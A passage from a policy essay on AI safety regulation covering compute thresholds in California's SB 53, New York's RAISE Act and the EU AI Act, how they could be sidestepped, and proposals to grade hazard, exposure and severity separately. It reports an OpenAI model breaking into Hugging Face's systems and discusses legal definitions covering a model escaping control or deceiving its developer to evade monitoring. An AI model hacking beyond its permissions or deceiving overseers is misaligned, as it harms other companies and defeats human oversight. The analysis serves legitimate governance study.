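| 0 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 16 | 1 × 10^26 | No | Yes |
| 32 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 48 | 2.5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 80 | 6 × 10^24 | No | No |

After 16 months, a developer could match the original model using training compute exactly at California's threshold. The law covers only models above that threshold, so it would not cover the new model, even if the developer had not tried to evade it.

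How much this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it may keep working fairly well, because the leading developers keep using more compute as well as better methods. SB 53's findings mostly describe this aim, though they also state that models behind the frontier may become dangerous and need further legislation. But if a model could help someone build a weapon in 2026, a cheaper model with the same ability in 2029 will be just as hazardous, and far more people may have access to it.

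A developer can also use less compute to train a model and more to run it. Suppose that letting a model compute ten times as long on each answer improves its results as much as tripling its training compute. (The real ratio varies by task.) A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations could then match one trained with 2.1 × 10^26. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act counts the compute used to run a model, so the first model stays below the threshold.

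The longer answers cost money, and the total depends on how many the model gives. If an ordinary answer takes 10^15 operations and a long one takes 10^16, the extra computation cancels the developer's saving in training after about 16 billion long answers. A popular chatbot might give that many, but an attacker who needs a few thousand good attempts at breaking into a network would never need so many. This route is therefore cheapest for the kind of use that worries legislators. GPT-6 Astra's 29-hour attack on a web browser shows how much computation a single hard task can use.

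### Splitting, distilling and modifying

The simplest way to evade a compute threshold would be to train a model in stages and call each stage a new model. The state laws prevent this by counting compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original run's total. Moving work from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore doesn't help either, though it would under a limit on perplexity. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), similarly treat everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. They also count the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic training data.

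Distillation is harder to deal with, because a small model trained on the outputs of a large one picks up much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in the State Senate in March 2025, covered any model distilled from a frontier model. The version the governor signed that December still had a distillation clause, with a $5 million compute-cost test, but the final text has none. A large developer that distils its own frontier model still has duties for the original. But if the small model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, it seems to need no risk report of its own, even if it is the one most people use.

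Another gap arises when two companies train the same model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases the weights, and another trains it further with 4 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is above California's threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more computing power than the threshold on the model, and neither company has. On a literal reading, neither company is a frontier developer even though the model is a frontier model, but a court might count the first company's work towards the second company's total.

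Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this case the modification uses half, so the second company would be responsible. The rule creates another threshold, since a company that used 30% would normally not take on those duties.

None of these laws adds up the training compute of separate models. A developer could train four models with 9 × 10^25 operations each, one for code, one for biology and so on, and build a product that sends each question to the right one. The product would draw on 3.6 × 10^26 operations without containing a frontier model. Similarly, a plant can stay below the Toxics Release Inventory's threshold for each of three solvents even if their total exceeds it. Regulators might argue that the four models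 should count as one.

### Motive and evidence

The wording of the laws shows that a developer could use these routes, but not whether any developer has. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* reports that some observers worry the thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", which is a prediction about incentives rather than an observed case.

Any avoidance would be hard to recognise. Developers already want to train efficiently because computing is expensive, so a capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is weak evidence of a wish to avoid the law. Economists found bunching in American air permits by comparing tens of thousands of facilities, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded California's threshold at the time. SB 53 also does not require developers below the threshold to publish their training compute, so outsiders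 would lack the data they most need.

The motive is probably weak for now, at least in the American states. California's maximum penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that could have to pay it, and the largest developers were publishing safety frameworks before the law required them. Weakening a flagship model to avoid paperwork would make little sense. The motive would grow if crossing the line brought a mandatory audit or a delay before release. It is already somewhat stronger in the EU, where fines are larger.

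New York dropped its distillation clause and cut its penalties between the first bill and the final law. According to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) essay, critics of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, complained that a fixed compute threshold could become obsolete and miss smaller models with worrying abilities. SB 1047's successor also has a fixed compute threshold, with an annual review.

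### What experts thought of each threshold

Specialists were lukewarm about compute thresholds even before most of these laws passed. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts in September and October 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The team, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford, invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts. The 166 who took part came from universities, governments, companies and civil society, and rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

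| Type of threshold | How the survey defined it | Average support for having one |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do, together with adequate safeguards | 1.13 |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | 1.07 |
| Red line | Abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards | 1.01 |
| Training compute | Computation used to train the model | 0.28 |

A statement about compute thresholds also divided respondents more than any other in the survey. They agreed more on what the thresholds are for. Respondents mostly agreed that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20), and moderately supported using it to select models for closer scrutiny (0.68). Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against even that use (−0.17), while everyone else supported it (0.79). Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so the size of this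 gap is uncertain, but companies that would face the scrutiny have an obvious reason to support it less.

Respondents also expected problems with the other types of threshold. They agreed that companies may play down risks to stay within a risk threshold (1.44) and that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to apply (1.21). They agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56), yet compute, the least popular measure, is probably the easiest to verify.

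The natural approach is to use training compute as a filter and test the models it catches, as LawAI, a legal research group, recommended to California. The EU's law works roughly this way. The filter misses dangerous models below the compute threshold unless a regulator can also designate them individually.

The survey had no direct question on whether thresholds are a good idea, and its 98 questions about them may have suggested to respondents that they are. Its definition of a capability threshold also includes safeguards, so the high score doesn't show support for grading hazard alone.

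### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The American laws use training compute to determine which models they cover, and severity to determine which dangers a large developer has to assess. In California and New York, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher bar, since it counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions. A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage could therefore meet the legal threshold but fall below OpenAI's.

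The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Under these conditions, a billion-dollar cyberattack seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the model, because a person was supervising it. This omission is strange because misuse by people is the main reason OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities. The words "single incident" could also exclude a model that defrauds 200,000 people of $10,000 each, or $2 billion in total, because a developer could argue that these are 200,000 incidents.

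Under one exclusion, developers can disregard information that is already public in a similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than a foundation model. A company therefore can't excuse its model's advice on weapons by showing that a rival's chatbot gives similar advice, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies partly allow this.

The severity figures had a practical effect in 2026. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This is consistent with the law's text, under which an incident normally counts only if it injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside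 a test designed to provoke such deception.

A threshold this high seems wrong for incident reports, which are supposed to warn the government of dangers before they become disasters. A model breaking into another company's network is such a warning, even if nobody is hurt. The law's author, Scott Wiener, blamed the governor for preferring a narrower law to SB 1047. On 18 September the governor ordered state agencies to recommend, among other things, wider incident reporting. Moses gives the deadline as 16 November.

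### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice to show how they meet the AI Act's duties. Its safety chapter requires more than either state law does. Signatories must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The list has already helped bring manipulation back into OpenAI's published policies.

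For each risk, a signatory defines tiers and the safeguards for each tier. METR's template, an unofficial example of a compliant policy, includes a tier for models that can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company would have to protect the model's weights against most malicious attackers. Before releasing it, the company would have to check the identity of anyone who wanted to use its advanced hacking abilities. The Code doesn't prescribe these tiers, so two companies could put the same model in different ones.

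The template also separates three kinds of information about a model:

- *Capabilities* are what it can do, such as hacking or deceiving people. These correspond to hazard.
- *Propensities* are what it tends to do, such as seeking power or resisting changes to its goals. Chemicals have no equivalent, since methanol has no inclination to be swallowed.
- *Affordances* are what its setting allows, including its tools, the number of its users and how closely people oversee it. These are mostly exposure.

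This is much closer to separate grading than a compute line is. Under the template, a company that gives an existing model powerful new tools would have to reassess the model if the change were material, even though the model's training compute hadn't changed. But the separation doesn't extend to the grade, because the tiers depend on capabilities. Propensities and affordances help determine which risks the company examines and whether it accepts them.

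Combining the three into one score brings back the old problem. Emmerson and colleagues built a public dashboard that rates 18 models on the Code's four risks. It combines a safety score *s*, based on how models respond to harmful requests, with a capability score *c*:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user chooses the weight *w*, and a higher result is better. A capable, well-behaved model might have *s* = 80 and *c* = 60, and a weaker, less well-behaved one *s* = 50 and *c* = 20. If capability has no weight, the first model scores 80 and the second 50. If the two measures have equal weight, the first scores 57 and the second 63. Scores also fell by 14 to 37 points when the team used each model's worst response to a request instead of its average. The dashboard's best feature is a slider that lets users change the weight and see how the ranking changes, which they can't do with a company's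 published tier.

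## Proposals to grade hazard, exposure and severity separately

If a model is graded only on its capabilities, as under the EU Code's tiers, its grade stays the same when the developer changes who can use it.

### One model, three kinds of release

Suppose 1,000 criminals each attempt one serious cyberattack a year. Without AI, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $10 million. A new model raises the success rate to 3% for anyone who gets its full help. Then

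added loss per year = attackers who get help × rise in success rate × loss per success

In an example with 1,000 attackers a year, exposure is the number of attackers the model helps, hazard is the rise in their success rate (two percentage points), and severity is the loss per success ($10 million). If anyone can download the model, it helps all 1,000 attackers and 20 more succeed each year, which adds $200 million in losses. If the developer sells access behind safeguards that stop 95% of attackers, the model helps 50 and one more succeeds each year. If only vetted customers can use the model and five attackers get through the vetting, there is on average one extra success every ten years.

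| Release | Attackers who get help | Extra successes a year | Added loss at $10 million each | Added loss at $10 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 1,000 | 20 | $200 million | $200 billion |
| Safeguards stop 95% of attackers | 50 | 1 | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 5 | 0.1 | $1 million | $1 billion |

The hazard is the same in every row, so a capability threshold would treat the three releases alike even though their risk varies 200-fold. Severity can matter just as much. If each successful attack cost $10 billion, perhaps because the attackers could shut down a national power grid, vetted access would add $1 billion a year in losses, five times what open release adds at $10 million per successful attack.

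The $1 billion is an annual average. Each year there would be roughly a 10% chance of an extra $10 billion disaster, so a developer could easily go five years without a disaster and conclude that its vetting worked.

The example also assumes that safeguards stop skilled and unskilled attackers equally well. Suppose instead that the 50 who get past them are the most skilled, and that the model raises their success rate from 10% to 30%. They would have ten extra successes instead of one, at a cost of $100 million. The average success rate for all 1,000 attackers could still be 1% without the model and 3% with it. Hazard and exposure therefore can't be fully separated, because how much the model helps depends on who gets past the safeguards.

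### Working back from an acceptable risk

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes using a risk threshold to set capability thresholds. A regulator or developer first states how much risk it will accept. It then builds a risk model that maps how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. The developer can test for that level of ability, which is much easier than estimating the risk of every release from scratch.

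In the example, suppose a regulator will accept $20 million a year in added losses. The largest acceptable rise in the success rate is that amount divided by the product of the number of attackers who get help and the loss per success. If each success causes $10 million in losses, the limit is 0.2 percentage points for open release, 4 points with safeguards and 40 points with vetted access. At $10 billion per success, the limit is only 0.04 points even with vetted access. A single capability threshold therefore makes sense only for a particular kind of release and a particular severity.

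Koessler and colleagues think developers mostly ask whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and neglect how likely it is to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, for example when malicious people have no access to the model. Without a common unit of risk, a developer may also unintentionally be much stricter about one danger than another.

Choosing the limit is the difficult part. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British rules on transporting dangerous substances accept a chance of one in a million a year, while Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations require the chance to be no more than one in 100 billion. Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, but not to determine them until risk estimates become more reliable. That seems right, though it also lets developers disregard risk estimates they don't like.

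### Adding users and surroundings

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gathered experts to discuss how to sort AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards specified in advance for each tier. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), argues that developers should assess the abilities of a system's likely users and the setting in which they would use it, as well as what the system can do. Companies may need help with this, since governments are better placed to find out what terrorist groups can do with AI.

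The memo recommends numerical estimates of likelihood and severity where there is enough experience to support them, as in cybersecurity. Where there isn't, assessors would describe a set of concrete harmful scenarios and grade a system by how much of each scenario has occurred. If neither method worked, they would fall back on tiers based on capability alone.

A system would get a tier before training and again at several later points, including after release if circumstances changed. A new jailbreak or a newly skilled group of attackers could move a model into a higher tier even if nobody had altered it. Unlike the acute toxicity categories, the proposal by Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety buffer to each estimate, so that borderline systems go into the stricter tier, with larger buffers at higher levels of risk.

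Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI developed a framework that analyses where a system operates (the deployment environment), who or what might cause harm with it (the threat source) and which ability would make the harm possible (the enabling capability). The analysis produces "red lines", which are intolerable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which give early warning of them. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use with monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

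Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied this to 18 models available by July 2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the laboratory couldn't rule out the same for biology and chemistry. The models are now old, and Liu, Yu and colleagues updated the assessment in February 2026 in a paper with the same title.

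The 2025 tests show how hard it is to include deployment in the grade. They mostly measured what a model could do or tended to do, such as correcting mistakes in a laboratory protocol or refusing a dangerous question. The environment and the threat source helped to define the lines, but a model that anyone can download went through the same tests as one available only through a company's servers. Shanghai AI Lab assigned no zone for fraud by groups of AI agents working together, because it held that a model's capability alone can't determine that risk.

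### Estimating losses from cyberattacks

Researchers have begun to replace invented numbers, like those in the example, with estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, it estimates the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

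Researchers have calculated an attack's chance of success by breaking the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. An attacker who fails at any necessary step fails altogether, so a little help at every step can greatly increase the overall chance of success. If an attack has five steps and each works half the time, about 3% of attempts succeed. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 60%, about 8% succeed.

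To connect these factors to AI models, the team asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI able to solve a given hacking problem from a public benchmark. The experts gave ranges, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, because each expert had to make about 50 estimates for it. For the other scenarios, the team had a language model play five different experts. A computer simulation then drew values from the ranges many times to produce a distribution of yearly losses.

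The AI available in late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In some of them it mainly attracted more attackers, while in others it mainly improved attackers' chances of success or increased the damage. This is a good argument against relying on capability tests alone, since they don't measure how many people will try an attack or how much a victim will lose.

The figures are uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts did, more than ten times larger in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so the results don't measure how much a developer's safeguards would help.

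Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, list further weaknesses, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts:

- Most risk models treat their factors as independent. In reality, an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Ten factors have 45 pairs that might be related, so modelling every relationship quickly becomes impractical.
- A risk model covers only the scenarios its builders chose, so many estimates are probably too low. That is a particular problem when a regulator wants to know that risk is below a limit.
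- Nobody can check the estimates against past AI catastrophes, because none has happened.

Risk models may still be useful for comparisons. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models can disagree widely about yearly losses and still agree about which safeguard reduces them most. In the invented example, vetted access is the safest of the three releases however large the loss from each success. A prediction with a figure is also much easier to falsify than one containing the word "significantly", according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which describes the method behind the cyberattack study.

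### What developers' frameworks leave out

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%.

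Several of the lowest scores were for exposure and severity. No developer stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. Ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on tracking changes outside the model, such as attackers becoming more skilled. None of the twelve set a measurable target for the safeguards on a released model, such as fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeeding.

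The overall scores need some care to interpret. They are based on written commitments, so a careful company with a vague policy does badly. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced. The scorers worked at SaferAI, a non-profit, and some helped write the framework behind the criteria. SaferAI also contributed to the policy of G42, an AI company that came third. The standard is demanding, since a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score only 54%. But readers can fairly easily check that the risk limits and safeguard targets are missing, and those findings don't depend on how the criteria are weighted.

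*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reached a similar conclusion from a review of the literature. It found that many companies' frameworks concentrate on what models can do and tend to do, with "less systematic attention to affordances and deployment context". This can hide the effect of choices such as who can use a model and which other systems it connects to. Anthropic's current policy is a partial exception, because its threshold for misaligned AI depends on how much access a model has to sensitive assets.

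### Exposure can change overnight

The most practical objection to grading exposure is that the grade may not last. A developer, or someone who stole the model's weights, could publish them in an afternoon, and nobody could recall them afterwards. The exposure grade would immediately be out of date, although the hazard grade would still describe the model.

Repeating the assessment, as Caputo and colleagues recommend, works for changes that a developer can reverse. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can regrade the model and restrict access until it has a fix. It can't restrict access to published weights, so an open release should count as full exposure from the first day. The estimate should also allow for tools that people may later build to let a model do more than it could when its developer tested it.

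The estimate should also include the risk of theft. If a thief posted the weights of the vetted model in the example, the added loss would rise from $1 million to $200 million a year. Even a one-in-200 chance of this adds about $1 million in expected losses, as much as the five attackers who get through the vetting. For a model with restricted access, protecting the weights can therefore matter more than choosing the customers. The objection is partly right, because some protection should not depend on how few people can use the model today.

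### Severity is guesswork for unprecedented harms

*Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on AI risk analysis, observes that many potential harms "have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined". A severity grade for such a harm could be little more than a guess, even if it looked like a measurement.

But a severity grade needs much less precision than a forecast. In the example, vetted access adds more than the original $200 million only if a successful attack costs more than $2 billion. A developer may be confident that an attack would cost more than that without knowing whether it would cost $5 billion or $50 billion. Developers also have to guess at severity when they decide which dangers to track. OpenAI's cut-off, for example, is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A separate grade would show outsiders how far above that cut-off OpenAI thinks each danger is.

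This reply doesn't help with harms that nobody has thought of, and it helps only a little with loss of control, where Caputo and colleagues find severity especially hard to estimate. A developer could grade such a harm "unknown", as a chemical company must state what percentage of a mixture has unknown toxicity. That grade would need to bring some duties, or companies would have a reason not to investigate. But if it always counted as the worst grade, almost any new ability might need the strictest safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to apply strict safeguards for a fixed period while the developer investigates.

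### Grades are not quantities

A common shortcut is to grade likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. This is invalid because the grades give an order but not the distances between them. Suppose each step on both scales represents a tenfold increase:

| Attack | Likelihood grade | Severity grade | Product of the grades | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a power grid | 1 (0.001% a year) | 5 ($10 billion) | 5 | $100,000 |
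| On a hospital group | 2 (0.01% a year) | 3 ($100 million) | 6 | $10,000 |

The hospital attack gets the higher score but has a tenth of the other attack's expected loss. Adding the grades would put the two attacks in the right order, but only because each step between grades happens to be tenfold. Levels such as High and Critical have no fixed distance between them, so adding or multiplying them would mean little. According to Stelling and colleagues, NVIDIA defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability". Such a formula can work only if all three are quantities rather than ranks.

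This is a good objection to the shortcut, but not to separate grades. A developer can multiply numbers of attackers, probabilities and dollars, as in the first example. If it has only grades, it can use a table that lists what each combination requires instead of multiplying. Caputo and colleagues give an example grid in which an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm are both acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm are not. People can argue about each cell, and a strange result in one doesn't affect the rest.

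### Claiming low exposure to offset a high hazard

If low exposure reduces a developer's duties, the developer has a reason to claim it. Outsiders can test what a public model does, but they can't easily count the attackers who get past a company's filters. In the example, a developer that claims to stop 99.5% of attackers instead of 95% cuts its estimated added loss from $10 million to $1 million without improving anything. Honest developers can also misjudge their exposure, as Anthropic did during the eleven months when its contractors' conversations had no biological-weapons filters.

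Koessler and colleagues accept that risk thresholds encourage low estimates. They suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to assign different steps of an estimate to different assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with planning and another how much it helps with obtaining the pathogen. This would make it harder for any one person to control the overall estimate.

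In American air permitting, a limit on a plant's operating hours counts only if it is enforceable. A similar rule for AI could give a developer credit for a filter only after outside testers had measured how well it works, and only while the developer was obliged to keep it running. Few developers could get much credit on these terms today, because none of the twelve frameworks sets a measurable target for its safeguards.

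The combined risk can also be high when each developer honestly reports a low risk. If 20 developers release equally capable models and a different 50 attackers get past each one's safeguards, all 1,000 attackers get help and the added loss is back to $200 million. This is plausible because attackers can try one model after another. No developer can see this total by grading only its own models. Caputo and colleagues want governments to be able to see the combined risk from all companies.

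### A profile or a combined score

The Oxford memo and the Shanghai framework both propose that assessors consider hazard, exposure and severity separately, then combine them into one tier or zone instead of grading each one. The alternative is to publish separate grades, as a GHS label does for methanol's various hazards.

The difference matters most when two releases have the same total:

| Release | Rise in success rate | Attackers who get help | Loss per success | Added loss per year |
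|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 2 points | 1,000 | $10 million | $200 million |
| Vetted | 2 points | 5 | $2 billion | $200 million |

A combined score would rate the two models as equally risky, which on average they are, but they call for different responses. Restricting access to the open model would prevent most of its added loss. Access to the vetted model is already restricted, so its developer would have to improve the vetting, remove the dangerous ability or withhold the model. A regulator who sees only a combined figure of $200 million can't tell which problem the developer has.

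A profile is also easier to keep up to date. When OpenAI moves a group of customers to a higher access tier for Astra, it changes exposure but not the model's hacking ability, so only the exposure grade would need revising. If the company gave Astra new tools, it would have to reconsider the hazard grade as well.

However, someone has to combine the grades to decide whether to release a model. Without a stated rule for combining them, the developer could emphasise whichever grade looked mildest. A combined estimate also lets a regulator compare cyber and biological risks in the same units. Developers should therefore publish the separate grades, the combined result and the rule used to combine them, so that readers can change the weights, as they can on the public dashboard for the EU Code's risks.

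### Duties that follow from hazard alone

Three duties should apply to a sufficiently hazardous model however few people can use it:

- *Protecting the weights.* Theft can turn the lowest exposure into the highest. Caputo and colleagues suggest that regulators might mandate this protection regardless of cost, even if they let companies choose their other safeguards.
- *Monitoring the model during training and internal use.* The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released, so a grade based on the number of customers would have missed the danger.
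- *Disclosing what the model can do* to the regulator and to companies that build products on it. They can't judge their own exposure without this, just as an employer can't plan ventilation without knowing what is in the drum.

Other duties should depend on exposure. A model that ten researchers use in a closed laboratory doesn't need the filters and identity checks of one with millions of users. Severity should affect how sure a developer has to be before it goes ahead, and the larger safety buffers in the Oxford memo would help with this. Severity should also affect who makes the decision. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer whose risk estimate exceeds a threshold might have to notify its board or a regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

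A developer can't both protect a model's weights and publish them, so a duty to protect weights that depended only on hazard would end open release for every model above the hazard threshold, including one whose worst use was defacing shop websites. The duty therefore also needs a minimum severity. If each successful attack caused $10 million in losses, a government might accept the added loss from an open model in return for its benefits to researchers and small companies. If each caused $10 billion, the same release would add $200 billion in losses a year, and it is hard to imagine benefits that would justify that. Caputo and colleagues go further and argue that some extremely capable systems may be too dangerous to deploy at all while attackers can still remove or get around their safeguards.
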